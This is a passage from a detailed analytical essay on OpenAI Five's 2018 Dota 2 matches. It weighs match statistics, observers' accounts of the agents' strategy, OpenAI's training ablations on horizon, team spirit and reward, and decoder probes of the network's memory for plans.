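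The change probably weakened the agents somewhat, but they would probably have been underdogs without it. OpenAI's Raiman and Brockman both said that, before the event, the team put its chance of winning at 30% to 40%. If the agents had a 35% chance of winning each game, they had a 42% chance of losing both, so a 0–2 result shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate much.

### How much eight games can establish

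If the agents had the same chance of winning each of the eight games against the casters, Team Secret, paiN and Big God, their three wins give an estimated win rate of 37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 76%. With a true win rate of 9%, the agents would win three or more of eight games about once in 40 tries. With a true rate of 76%, they would win three or fewer about as often. The results are therefore consistent with agents that would lose to professionals nearly every time, but also with agents that would beat them three times in four.

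Splitting the games by opponent makes this worse:

| Opponent | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Casters | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Team Secret | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| The two teams at The International | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| All eight games | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |

Even these intervals suggest too much precision, because they assume a constant chance of winning, and the chance clearly varied. In one game the audience deliberately chose a weak lineup for the agents, who lost. Excluding that game leaves three wins in seven and an interval of 10% to 82%. Team Secret improved between its first game and its second. The network, the rules and the game version all changed between 9 and 22 August, so the last two games tested a different system from the first six.

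The lengths of the games are more informative than the score. All three wins took less than 25 minutes and all five losses took more than 35. If length had nothing to do with the result, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three wins were the three shortest games. Berner and colleagues describe the same pattern in the play of the early agents, which preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later, so they won quickly if they got ahead but had no way to recover if they fell behind.

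Part of the gap comes from how the games ended. In all three wins, the human team surrendered before the Ancient fell, which shortened the game. The agents didn't surrender, and in the third Benchmark game they played on for more than half an hour from a predicted 2.9% chance of winning, when a human team might have given up much sooner. Surrenders could easily account for several minutes of the difference, but hardly for the whole gap between Secret's 17-minute surrender and its 49-minute win.

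In May, the agents won long games against weaker players from OpenAI's staff. Against the strong teams in August, they won no game that lasted more than 25 minutes. An advantage in early fights that faded as the game went on would explain this pattern, particularly since unlimited healing helped sustain the first attacks. But good opponents are also better at surviving those attacks and at playing the rest of the game, so we can't tell from the game lengths whether the agents lost the long games because they planned poorly or because their opponents were better players.

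## What players and commentators saw in the games

The people who played against OpenAI Five, or watched it closely, could judge its individual decisions as well as its results. In June, much of what they described looked like strategy. After The International in August, they usually said the agents were superb at fighting but bad at planning.

### Signs of strategy in June

OpenAI reported in June that the agents repeatedly gave up their own safe lane in exchange for control of the enemy's. A safe lane is where a team can farm most easily, so a team that makes this trade gives up gold at first and comes out ahead only if it gains more on the other side of the map. Professionals had adopted it in the previous few years, and by 2018 it was their prevailing tactic. Blitz, who played against the agents in June and again at the Benchmark, said he had learned it only after eight years of play,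 when Team Liquid, a professional team, told him about it.

The agents also moved on from the early game sooner than their opponents. They ambushed players who strayed too far up a lane (a gank) and gathered to take towers before the other side could organise a response. Their support heroes got a lot of early gold and experience, which human teams usually keep for their cores. OpenAI thought this made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could win fights and finish the game quickly. Blitz called the teamwork "overwhelming" and said, "It feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy."

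OpenAI presented these habits alongside its claim that existing algorithms can produce long-term planning when run at sufficient scale. The agents were mediocre at last-hitting but chose objectives much as professionals do. This strengthened OpenAI's belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

The safe-lane trade supports that belief, because it gives up something now for a later gain and requires heroes in different lanes to act together. Early grouping is weaker evidence. An agent that cared only about the next half-minute would also group up and attack a tower if it expected to win the fight, since damaging a tower earns reward from the first hit. In June, OpenAI Five also had couriers bringing endless healing, so it had little reason to stop. The gold for supports may have been part of a plan to peak early, or a leftover from early training, when low team spirit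 rewarded each hero mainly for its own gold.

### Following plans and making them

The writer gwern accepted OpenAI's claim, writing in the June Reddit thread that the most interesting result for the field was that PPO and an LSTM could learn long-range planning with enough brute force, even with "absurdly short time horizons". Irpan had expected long games to require something besides PPO and found this the most surprising part of the announcement. Irpan had thought hardware and software contributed about equally to AI capabilities, but now leaned towards 60% for hardware. Both were responding to OpenAI's own description of the games, so their agreement isn't separate evidence that the agents planned.

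The July 2018 blog post *Thoughts on Esport AIs* agreed that the safe-lane trade was complex strategy, but argued that the training process had made the plan and the agents only followed it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues similarly that animals can be competent without understanding what they do, because evolution did the planning. On this view, an agent with excellent control of its hero might beat professionals once it could recognise and respond to a few dozen tactical and strategic patterns. The post predicted that if the public could play against such an agent, someone would still find a strange strategy that beat it.

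A habit learned in training can still count as planning ahead if the agent gives up something now that only a later gain would justify. Whether the network works out that gain afresh in each game matters little for planning. It matters more for adaptation, because learned patterns are of little use against a plan that fits none of them.

### The game against paiN

At the start of the first game at The International, three of the agents' heroes walked around in circles while paiN's players explored the map, according to The Register. PaiN got the first kill, and the two sides then traded kills fairly evenly. About a third of the way through, the agents began to win the fights and collect more gold. Synced also reported that they had a slight lead in gold in the middle of the game, but said they didn't press it and kept losing towers. The agents lost the game despite having more kills than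 paiN, 45 to 41.

PC Gamer was less positive about the agents' gold, writing that they very rarely matched the human players. It was judging both games together, and the agents' lead against paiN was small, so the accounts may not conflict much. The games researcher Mike Cook, who live-tweeted the match, reported that paiN was ahead on both gold and objectives by the 43rd minute.

The Verge's *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* (2018) describes an "unusual fixation" with the monster Roshan as one of the agents' key mistakes. Going for Roshan sometimes gave an important hero an extra life, but at other times it left the agents' territory undefended and let paiN advance. According to the thread where gwern collected Cook's comments, the agents even sacrificed part of their base for Roshan. The Register also reported that they lingered outside Roshan's lair,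 which wastes time.

Synced reported that the agents seemed overtrained, and spent too much time checking Roshan's health and attacking whenever they saw a chance. The checking probably came from training with randomised Roshan health. Checking was worthwhile in training because Roshan might be nearly dead, but in a real match he starts at full health, so checking usually wastes time.

Observers also noticed that the agents timed their ultimates badly. An ultimate is a hero's most powerful ability, and it often takes a long time to recharge. Cook saw the agents' Death Prophet cast hers with no enemies nearby, and their Gyrocopter use a disabling spell on one tiny monster. The agents also misused the Refresher Shard, an item that makes spells and other items available again at once. Cook suspected they had little experience with the shard, because it appears only when Roshan dies for the third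 time.

Some of the wasted spells may have been accidents. An agent makes 450 decisions a minute and, at least in training, chooses each action at random according to the probabilities it has assigned. If the probability of casting a pointless ultimate is 1 in 2,000 at each decision, the agent has about a 20% chance of casting it within a minute. But random choice can't easily explain why a hero would make the same mistake repeatedly, as one did in the second game.

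The Verge credited the agents with decisive plays, such as sacrificing isolated heroes that a human team might have tried and failed to save. OpenAI said the agents regained ground in the middle of the game before losing to "various high-level strategic pushes". Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI had a different worry from most observers, telling Synced that the agents might have put long-term goals so far ahead of short-term reward that they collected too little gold early on.

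### The game against the Chinese team

OpenAI changed the reward after the first defeat. Filip Wolski, one of its engineers, said in The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) that the team had lowered the rewards for things like kills and gold, hoping that the agents would focus more on winning. If Raiman was right about the early gold, the change could have made the problem worse. It probably had little effect either way, because a full day of training at that summer's pace produced about 1,700 new versions of the network, or roughly 2% of the run so far.

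The agents started the second game more aggressively. They headed for the towers within two minutes, hunted enemies as a group and took a 9–4 lead in kills. The Chinese players narrowed the gap and built up gold, although they had fewer towers standing. At 23 minutes the teams were about even on kills and towers. Nearly two-thirds of the way through, the agents lost two towers while fighting Roshan. The humans then won the big fights with better items, took all the remaining towers and destroyed the Ancient.

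Losing two towers for Roshan may have been a trade that OpenAI had trained the agents to make, rather than a mistake. In the final system's reward, the Aegis is worth 5 points to every hero and an outer tower 2.25, so a team that wins the Aegis and loses two outer towers comes out half a point ahead. If the August weights were similar, the trade may have increased the agents' reward then too.

The Chinese team gave much of its gold to one hero. According to The Verge's article *OpenAI's Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018), one player slowly gathered resources while the other four kept the agents occupied. The agents didn't seem to notice, and by the end that hero was strong enough to help overwhelm them. Cook called this a natural style for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

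The agents' reward reflected little of the danger of letting one enemy hero collect much of the gold. It subtracted the enemy team's average, so 1,000 gold for one enemy hero lowered the reward as much as 200 gold for each of the five. Concentrating the gold on one hero is more dangerous only because of fights much later in the game, and the agents' training discounted later rewards. If the weight of a future reward halves every five minutes, a loss 20 minutes away counts for about 6% of its full weight. Even with a half-life of ten minutes, it counts for only a quarter.

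In both games, the agents struggled to recover once the humans had a large lead. The match commentators speculated that the agents, like the Go program AlphaGo, preferred a narrow but likely win to a large but uncertain one, and so never learned to take the risks that a losing team needs to take. This seems doubtful, because OpenAI Five's shaped reward did favor winning by more, through extra gold and towers, and because one side falls behind in almost every game of self-play, which gave the agents plenty of practice at losing. However, they had only fallen behind against copies of themselves, which would presumably use a lead differently from a professional team.

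PC Gamer reported that both human teams also spent some time "griefing" the agents by trapping them in situations they didn't know how to escape. The Wire reported that the heroes stayed together unnecessarily, which left them open to attack. They also kept fighting as if their items would reach them anywhere, although they now shared one courier. This behavior seems left over from the months of training with five couriers, when staying together near the enemy's towers had worked well.

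### Tactics, strategy and unfamiliar opponents

During the match Cook said, "The bots are bad at the big decisions, but the small ones? Surgical." After the first game he tweeted that the agents were still very good from moment to moment but seemed "bad at macro-level decisions", according to TechRadar, which reproduced the tweet. He also thought they were much less aggressive than at the Benchmark, and probably worse.

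The kill count supports Cook's view, since a team that kills more heroes than its opponents and still loses its towers is winning fights without turning them into progress. The way the agents fought also surprised people. Cook told The Verge that humans would often win a fight and relax, expecting the other team to retreat, whereas the agents would take any kill they could see. The Benchmark players had told PC Gamer something similar. Fogged said that human teams stop to wonder whether they are stronger, while the agents would "instantly know" and attack. This excellent tactical judgement could have produced most of the early victories without much planning.

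Cook also thought that some heroes suited the agents better than others, which mattered at The International because the agents couldn't choose their own line-ups there. In Computing's *Video games, not killer robots, might hold the future of AI*, he named Gyrocopter and Sniper, with their high damage and powerful ultimates, as heroes that clearly suited the agents, and Tidehunter as a worse fit. But the agents had Gyrocopter against paiN, so an unsuitable line-up can't fully explain that defeat.

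Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher and Dota 2 fan who blogs as Smerity, was more willing to believe that the odd play might be right. In *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, written the day before that match, he estimated that people play about 20 million games of Dota a day and that OpenAI Five played over two million. The two groups had rarely played each other, so each had developed its own standard tactics. A move that looks weird to people might guard against a tactic that wins among the bots. The bots' tactics might be better than people's if self-play had already exposed them to most human strategies. Otherwise, the bots might have overfitted, learning to beat only opponents like themselves.

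Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for the second game. Giving one hero most of the gold is an ordinary human plan, yet the agents didn't visibly respond to it. They may not have seen this plan often in training, because they played against copies of themselves, which attacked so early that a hero could rarely farm undisturbed for long.

Merity had also hoped to see the agents lose, because they had won their earlier games too easily to need anything complex. He wanted to know whether they would change their approach when they couldn't push as a group, for instance by splitting up to farm safely or attack behind enemy lines. The Wire's description suggests they mostly didn't. Merity still regarded the defeats as a "bump in the road" and wanted to study the games for new strategies.

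Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, told The Verge that the matches showed reinforcement learning handling far more complexity than most researchers might have imagined, but he also suggested that long-term thinking would need new systems. Two defeats are weak evidence for that need. The agents had trained with one courier for less than a week, and the same design may plan better after ten months of training than it did after seven weeks.

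### Brockman's reply

Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought people were reading too much into the agents' mistakes. He told The Outline that one agent had kept using its ultimate at the wrong time in the second game, and that many people had already concluded from this that bots can't think strategically. In response, he described a semi-professional who played an early bot in the one-against-one project. After the first few games, the player beat the bot every time and blamed its losses on its strange habits. A week later he lost, and he never won again, even though the bot still had those habits. Brockman argued that the habits couldn't have been important, or the system would have got rid of them.

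The story is a good reason not to read much into one odd habit. A habit that looks terrible to an expert can do almost no harm, and in this case the expert had clearly misjudged why he was winning.

But training doesn't reliably remove habits that do matter. Self-play corrects a mistake only if copies of the agent punish it often enough. The one-against-one bot could beat the world's best players and still fall for the creep-luring trick, and OpenAI Five's training didn't find the improvement that came from setting 128 unneeded parameters to zero. An agent that wastes an ultimate loses little if the opposing copy doesn't take advantage, but the same mistake against paiN could lose a decisive fight.

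The story also doesn't show that the bot had learned to plan. One-against-one play is mostly micro, so the bot could have overtaken the semi-professional just by fighting more precisely. Brockman also said it was hard to pinpoint exactly why the bots get so good. If that's true, it is also a problem for OpenAI's June claim, because inferring strategy from a safe-lane trade requires as much caution as inferring a lack of strategy from a wasted ultimate.

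Brockman's critics had other evidence besides one wasted ultimate. The agents repeatedly went to Roshan, they lost towers in both games while keeping up in kills, and the farmed hero helped decide the second game. Brockman didn't address any of this in his reply. His team's estimate of its chances, 30–40%, makes the defeats unsurprising but doesn't help explain them.

Brockman's claims about the future were easier to defend. In a tweet of 24 August, which Packt Hub quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had yet to reach the limits of current AI technology and that its learning curves hadn't levelled off. Both claims can be true even if Cook was right about the agents that played in Vancouver.

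### Patterns and reasons

Expert observers are good at recognising patterns and finding weaknesses that opponents can exploit, but much less reliable at explaining why an agent does something. After the defeats, the games researcher Julian Togelius asked on Twitter how anyone could tell long-term strategy from behaviour that only looks like it.

PC Gamer reported that the agents often placed wards in awkward spots at the Benchmark, and Synced reported that they wasted wards on areas they could already see. OpenAI at first blamed the shared head for walking and warding, but the habit continued after that was fixed. In the 2019 question session that gwern archived, a team member suggested that the agents drop wards to make room for more valuable items, though they added that "we can only theorize". A script bought the wards, so an agent might well have carried some it had no use for. If the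 suggestion is right, dropping four wards in one place was a sensible way to free up space rather than a sign that the agents didn't understand what wards are for.

In the second Benchmark game, a human player trapped one of the agents' heroes with Fissure, an ability that creates a wall, and the hero stood still instead of trying to escape. PC Gamer wondered whether the agent was confused. In the 2019 session, a participant explained that the agents could detect a Fissure only when a hero failed to move as expected, and an OpenAI engineer agreed that the team had left some things out of the observations. The trap exposed a weakness, but the cause was probably missing information rather than bad planning.

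Even experienced players can disagree about whether a choice is a mistake. A commenter in gwern's thread on the first game at The International complained that the agents gave the Aegis to supports, who contribute less damage. Before the Benchmark, Merity had suggested that human players might be giving the Aegis to the wrong heroes because they can't rely on their team-mates' skill. The games don't show which of them was right.

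Observers' reports are fairly good evidence of coordination, because it is visible in how the heroes act together. Almost everyone who described the agents praised their teamwork in fights. The safe-lane trade and the sacrifice of isolated heroes are more informative, because they involve heroes who are far apart. Merity noted that people often teleport to a team-mate out of loyalty when they should stay where they are, and the agents seem to have avoided this. The main evidence against coordination is the agents' reluctance to split up in the August games.

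It is harder to judge by watching whether the agents planned ahead. The safe-lane trade suggests that they did and the Roshan trips suggest that they didn't, but both could be habits that training rewarded for other reasons. Raiman said in the 2019 session that long-term planning is "definitely confounded with other aspects of gameplay". An observer can't replay the same moment with an agent trained on a shorter horizon to check whether it still makes the trade.

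The observers' evidence that the agents adapted poorly is stronger, because it depends less on knowing the agents' reasons. Cook noted that players who get many games against OpenAI's bots find ways to "crack the AI open", and Team Secret had done so within one evening. At The International, the agents did not visibly respond when the Chinese team carried out a common plan. One game is a small sample, and scripted purchases kept the agents from buying anything to counter the farmed hero, but they could still have hunted it down and don't seem to have tried.

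## Controlled training experiments

OpenAI trained agents that differed in one setting and compared how well they played, which let it test what spectators had to guess. Berner and colleagues report a series of these experiments, known as ablations. The team ran most of them to find out what made training fast, but several also bear on planning and coordination.

Repeating the full training run would have cost too much, so most of the experiments used a much smaller one. That run used 6,400 CPU cores to play the games, compared with 128,000 in June 2018, and covered about a week of early training. OpenAI measured the results in TrueSkill, a rating computed from games against 83 reference agents. Random play scores 0, OpenAI's scripted bot about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. Most of the comparisons stop at a rating of 175. An agent at that level would have practically no chance against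 the version that beat OG, since a gap of just 8.3 points means an 80% win rate.

Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, which corresponds to a win rate of roughly 58%. Most other settings were apparently run only once, so a small difference between them could easily be luck. OpenAI designed, ran and reported all of these experiments itself.

### Longer horizons

The horizon experiment started from a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds. OpenAI continued training it with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds, for up to about 2,000 more versions of the network, and measured how often each new agent beat the original. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often, but the gains shrank at the top of the range.

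At these horizons, delayed rewards keep the following fractions of their value:

| Horizon | Reward 30 seconds away | 3 minutes away | 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 90 seconds | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 180 seconds | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 360 seconds | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 720 seconds | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Berner and colleagues concluded that training could assign credit accurately over long periods, and that the agents could learn to maximise rewards six to twelve minutes ahead. But an agent could also win more at a longer horizon because it had a better target, without following any plan that lasted for minutes. The shaped reward only approximates what wins games, and a short horizon makes the approximation worse. At a horizon of 180 seconds, the 5 points for a win 20 minutes away count for less than 0.01, so the agent plays almost entirely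 for gold, kills and nearby towers. At 720 seconds, the same win counts for about 0.9.

In a simple example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent at a fork with fixed rewards goes left when the discount factor γ is very low or very high, and right when it is in between. Raising γ changes the problem the agent is solving rather than making the agent better at planning.

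The two explanations overlap, though. To aim at a win 20 minutes away, an agent has to recognise which present situations tend to lead to one, and in a system without search, planning ahead is mostly this kind of recognition. The improvement also can't have come only from weighing the next half-minute better. Going from 180 to 360 seconds increases the weight of a reward 30 seconds away by less than 10%, but makes a reward ten minutes away count about five times as much. The agents that improved were probably benefiting from those later rewards.

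*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) suggests that the discount factor γ sets only an upper limit on the delays between action and reward that an agent is learning about. The actual delays may grow during training, as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. An agent with a 720-second horizon may therefore never learn a twelve-minute plan, even though the horizon is long enough for one.

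The win rates are moderate evidence that these agents acted for payoffs a few minutes away. They are better evidence than the observers could provide, because the agents came from the same starting point and differed only in their horizon. There would be strong evidence of planning if OpenAI had counted how often each agent gave up its safe lane and found that the trade became rare with a 45-second horizon.

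Changing the horizon changes what the value function has to predict, so every agent except the one that stayed at 180 seconds had to relearn its estimates. This makes the gains at 360 and 720 seconds more impressive, but it also means some of the shortfall at 45 and 90 seconds may have been temporary.

The diminishing returns may partly arise because a longer horizon adds noise to training. Hilton and colleagues measured this effect in a toy task in which a network labels handwritten digits and gets each reward immediately. With a longer horizon, the training method also credited each reward to earlier, irrelevant labels, and the number of labels the network needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon. In Dota 2, earlier actions often do affect later rewards, so a longer horizon adds useful information as well as noise.

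More recent work on small tasks finds the same trade-off. In *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026), short horizons kept early learning stable on two classic control problems, but the agents needed longer horizons to credit delayed rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained agents to tune another algorithm, reports that a higher γ helped long-range planning but made learning less stable. Both results support OpenAI's practice of starting with a short horizon and lengthening it.

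OpenAI may have lengthened the agent's horizon more than it needed to. Rerun, a second agent OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019, used a horizon of only 360 seconds and still overtook the version that beat OG. Berner and colleagues concluded that the original run's increase from 360 to 840 seconds hadn't been important.

### Team spirit and lane assignment

OpenAI did small training runs with team spirit (τ) set to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At the start, the heroes learned fastest at 0, where each kept its own reward. The runs at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run at 0.5 was the fastest to reach ratings of 150 to 175.

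This fits the simplified noise calculation given earlier, in which detecting the effect of a hero's own action takes 11% more samples at τ = 0.5 than at τ = 0, and 56% more at τ = 0.75. Sharing rewards therefore requires few extra samples up to about τ = 0.5, and a hero that can already fight can benefit from considering its team-mates.

The run at τ = 1 used that value from the beginning. OpenAI never tested whether 1 is best for skilled agents, although the main run ended with it. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that it is, because they ultimately care about the team's reward. A value of 1 can't have been essential, since Rerun, at 0.8, overtook the version that played OG. The runs also don't show how well completely selfish heroes would coordinate, because even at τ = 0 all five receive the rewards for towers, barracks and winning.

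OpenAI compared a training run that used lane assignment with one that didn't, and found little benefit. This suggests the agents could learn to play well without a penalty for leaving their lanes. The comparison used TrueSkill, which measures how often an agent beats other bots, not how it uses the map. Berner and colleagues don't say whether the agents without lane assignment went back to moving as a group of five.

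We can't infer from either experiment what the June 2018 agents needed. The small runs used a 4,096-unit LSTM and normally a pool of 17 heroes. OpenAI adopted that pool only after a game update in December 2018, so the runs probably date from 2019. The June agents had a quarter as many LSTM units, five heroes and more bugs. They also had five invulnerable couriers, which could keep a group of five healed in one lane almost indefinitely. Grouping in one lane, the habit that lane assignment discouraged, was therefore probably more rewarding in June than in the later game.

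Stopping early is a separate problem, because opponents rated 150 may not punish a habit that professionals would.

Settings can also interact. Divine Rapier is an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where anyone can pick it up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their rating fell, and it rose again only when OpenAI banned the item. The original run didn't have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because τ had already reached 1 when they introduced the item. If so, an experiment on Divine Rapier would have had opposite results depending on the value of τ.

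OpenAI's June announcement included one comparison using that month's five-hero code, between a training run of the version that beat the amateurs and a run with various bugs fixed. Because the runs differed by several fixes, the comparison can't show what any one fix contributed.

### Rewarding only the result

OpenAI twice tried training agents with a reward based only on whether they won or lost. These experiments are the most direct test of the objection that the agents' strategy came from the shaped reward.

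The 2018 test trained an agent without shaped rewards on the one-against-one game, using 4,500 CPU cores and 16 GPUs. The agent learned about ten times more slowly than with shaped rewards and seemed to stall for a while in the middle of training. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot. The comparison isn't clean, because the best bot had benefited from months of improvements.

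In the later five-hero test, the agent reached a TrueSkill of 155. The scripted bot's TrueSkill is about 100, so the agent would have beaten it nearly every time. Berner and colleagues were surprised that the agent learned this much, although it needed far more play than the agent with shaped rewards.

The ratings from the two tests aren't comparable. OpenAI computed the one-against-one ratings from games between its one-against-one bots, but it used separate reference agents for the five-hero scale and set random play at 0. A bot rated 90 on the one-against-one scale could beat the best players in the world, while a five-hero agent with the same rating would lose to a scripted bot that can't beat amateurs.

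The five-hero test also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. This was more or less necessary, because at 180 seconds a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its value. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) makes the general point that shortening the horizon by lowering γ isn't feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare. Part of the slowdown may therefore have come from the longer horizon and the noise it adds.

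Based on the agent's games, Berner and colleagues thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. We would expect this if credit for the result spreads backwards through the game, because the agent would learn about the last fights first. If the system passes value estimates back in 34-second segments, information about a win must pass through about 70 segments to reach a decision made 40 minutes earlier.

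The agent got no reward for towers, kills or gold, yet its heroes still learned to fight together. This is fairly good evidence that coordination didn't depend on OpenAI's list of rewards. The heroes did have a strong incentive to cooperate, because all five receive the reward for winning, which has the same effect as setting τ to 1. The test is weaker evidence about planning, because an agent that plays the opening badly hasn't learned much about how early decisions affect the result, and OpenAI stopped far short of the level at which its agents met professionals. The shaped reward may only have saved time, or the agents may have needed it to learn the early game at all.

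The June announcement also describes an accidental result involving creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this in the one-against-one project. A team member later left a two-against-two model training during a holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without that reward, so longer training was enough in this case.

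### How much play the agents needed

Whether more play can generally replace advice depends on how much the agents learn from it. OpenAI tested this by varying the number of machines that played games while using a fixed number to train the network. With fewer new games, training used each sample more often. Using samples two or three times could halve the speed of learning. In the run with the most reuse, about six times per sample, the agent seems to have levelled off at a rating below 75, well short of the scripted bot's.

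Doubling the supply of games worked slightly better than the standard setting, even though training then ignored much of the data. This is probably because the system draws samples at random. With an average of one use per sample, about 37% of samples are never used and 26% are used more than once. Doubling the supply cuts the repeats to about 11%. The number of games running at once also changed in these experiments, so some of the effect may have come from changes in how varied the play was.

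The agents learned significantly more slowly from data that was only a few minutes old. OpenAI tested this by deliberately delaying samples by about eight versions of the network before training on them. Increasing the batch size, the amount of data in each update, eightfold let the agent reach a rating of 175 in about 40% as many updates, but required roughly three times as much play in total. Berner and colleagues expected larger batches to help more later in training, but they didn't test this.

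Hilton and colleagues compared how efficiently agents and people learn. They trained one-against-one agents with LSTMs of 8 to 4,096 units and used the results to estimate how an infinitely wide network would learn. They guessed that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as that network would after 5 billion timesteps, which would make people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. They call this estimate crude, and it favours people, who start with a lifetime of experience in recognising goals and threats.

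The same experiments produced a formula for how skill depends on the size of the network and the amount of play:

$$\frac{1}{I^{b}} = \frac{k_1}{N^{p}} + \frac{k_2}{E^{q}}$$

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of timesteps played, and I is the least computation needed to reach the same skill with a network of any size in the family. Hilton and colleagues fitted the other symbols, which are constants, to the data. More play eventually stops helping if the network is too small, because the first term stays large, and a larger network doesn't help much if there is too little play.

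In Hilton and colleagues' experiments on one-against-one Dota 2, the best network size grew roughly as the 0.76 power of the computation available. With ten times the computation, the best network would be almost six times as large and would train on only 1.7 times as much play. By the same rule, the eightfold increase in computation that OpenAI reported between The International and the OG match would justify a network nearly five times as large. OpenAI's network grew about 3.6 times, so enlarging it was probably sensible. The exponent is uncertain because Hilton and colleagues ran each network size only once on Dota 2, and they warn against conclusions that depend on its exact value.

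### From small runs to large ones

The hero-pool experiment is the only one of OpenAI's small-scale experiments that can be compared with something like a full-scale attempt. OpenAI trained small runs with pools of 5, 10, 17, 40 and 80 heroes and rated them all in games that used only the smallest pool. This put the runs with larger pools at a disadvantage, since they had spent most of their training on other heroes. Even so, the run with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than the one with 17, which means it needed about 25% more training to reach the same rating. Berner and colleagues suggested that a full-scale agent could learn 80 heroes with a similar slowdown.

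Expanding the hero pool at full scale went worse. OpenAI (2019) reported that going from 5 to 18 heroes had hardly slowed training, and that it expected the same when it added more after The International. It spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but not fast enough to be ready for professionals by the OG match. OpenAI didn't know why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones.

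These results don't strictly contradict each other, because in the small runs the agents learned every hero from scratch, while in the large run they had to learn the new heroes against opponents who had already mastered theirs. Still, anyone relying on the small runs would have expected adding seven heroes to cause little trouble. The lane-assignment and team-spirit results also come from small runs, and OpenAI published no full-scale check of either.

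Chance could also distort the results of the small runs. The run with five heroes did far worse than the others for its first 4,000 versions. Berner and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they think this run was unstable for reasons unrelated to the number of heroes. If they are right, a single run can be off by much more than the 2-point spread among the four repeats suggests.

Small experiments can predict the results of large ones if researchers run the small ones at several sizes and fit a trend. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did this for two other games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. Their trends accurately predicted performance and the best settings for runs with up to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI tested lane assignment, team spirit and the hero pool at only one small size, so there is no trend to extrapolate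 to the agents that played in 2018.

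## Reading plans from the network's internal state

The training experiments compared agents' win rates, which can rise for reasons other than planning. OpenAI also looked for plans inside the network. OpenAI Five never outputs a plan, but its LSTM's memory might contain something like "take the middle tower next". Berner and colleagues asked whether a hero plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

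### Predictions in 2018

The drafting program relied on an output that estimated the agents' chance of winning. After the Benchmark, OpenAI published a video of another output, which predicted where the hero Sven would be in six seconds. OpenAI said this output gave some insight into the model's planning. OpenAI also said it could train outputs to predict quantities such as last hits and tower counts.

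Neither output is good evidence of a plan. A hero walking down a lane will usually still be walking down it six seconds, or 45 timesteps, later. The win estimate covers a much longer period, but predicting the winner doesn't require intention. Berner and colleagues note that even spectators who have hardly played can estimate who is ahead. In the system they describe, training on the win estimate also adjusted the LSTM slightly, so the network may hold some of the information behind the estimate because OpenAI trained it to.

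### Training the decoders

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Jonathan Raiman, Susan Zhang and Filip Wolski tried to predict events further ahead. They reasoned that the LSTM's memory should contain information about future plans, because it was one of the few things that could keep a hero's actions consistent over a long stretch of play. They trained decoders, small networks that used a hero's LSTM state to predict future gold, kills and deaths, the places the hero would reach, the enemy buildings it would attack and the buildings its own team would lose. Training the decoders didn't change the LSTM, so they could use only information it already contained.

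A decoder needs a correct answer, or label, for every timestep it trains on. For an event such as the fall of a tower, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the tower is about to fall and 0 otherwise. The decay factor γ is 1 − 1/900 here, which gives a horizon of two minutes and is separate from the agent's own discount factor. The label is 1 when the tower falls and smaller the earlier the timestep: about 0.78 at 30 seconds before the fall, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90.

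Most of the 34-second slices (256 timesteps) used in training end before the next tower falls. The decoder's own output at the end of the slice then replaces the missing label, as with the winner prediction. Suppose a slice starts now and the middle tower will fall in 61 seconds, 200 timesteps into the second slice. The second slice contains the fall, so the label at its start is γ²⁰⁰, or 0.80. The first slice contains no fall. If the decoder has already learned to output 0.80 at the boundary, the label at the start of the first slice is 0.80 × γ²⁵⁶, or 0.60, which is the correct value for an event 61 seconds away. If the decoder is still untrained and outputs 0.10, the label is only 0.08. The decoder therefore has to learn to predict nearby events first, and can then use those predictions to learn about more distant ones, as the value function does.

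Taking the maximum bases the label on the next event. A sum would give a label of nearly 2 if two towers fell in quick succession. Raiman and his co-authors used a sum for rewards such as gold, where the total matters.

The output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. A value of 0.60 could mean that the tower will certainly fall in 61 seconds, or that it has a 75% chance of falling in 27 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these predictions as ordinary probabilities.

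### What the decoders predicted

The team tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using networks from different stages of training. It converted each output into a yes-or-no prediction with a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. It measured recall, the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. Predictions of the agents' own attacks on buildings were best after about 10,000 versions of the network. Predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at 56,000 versions.

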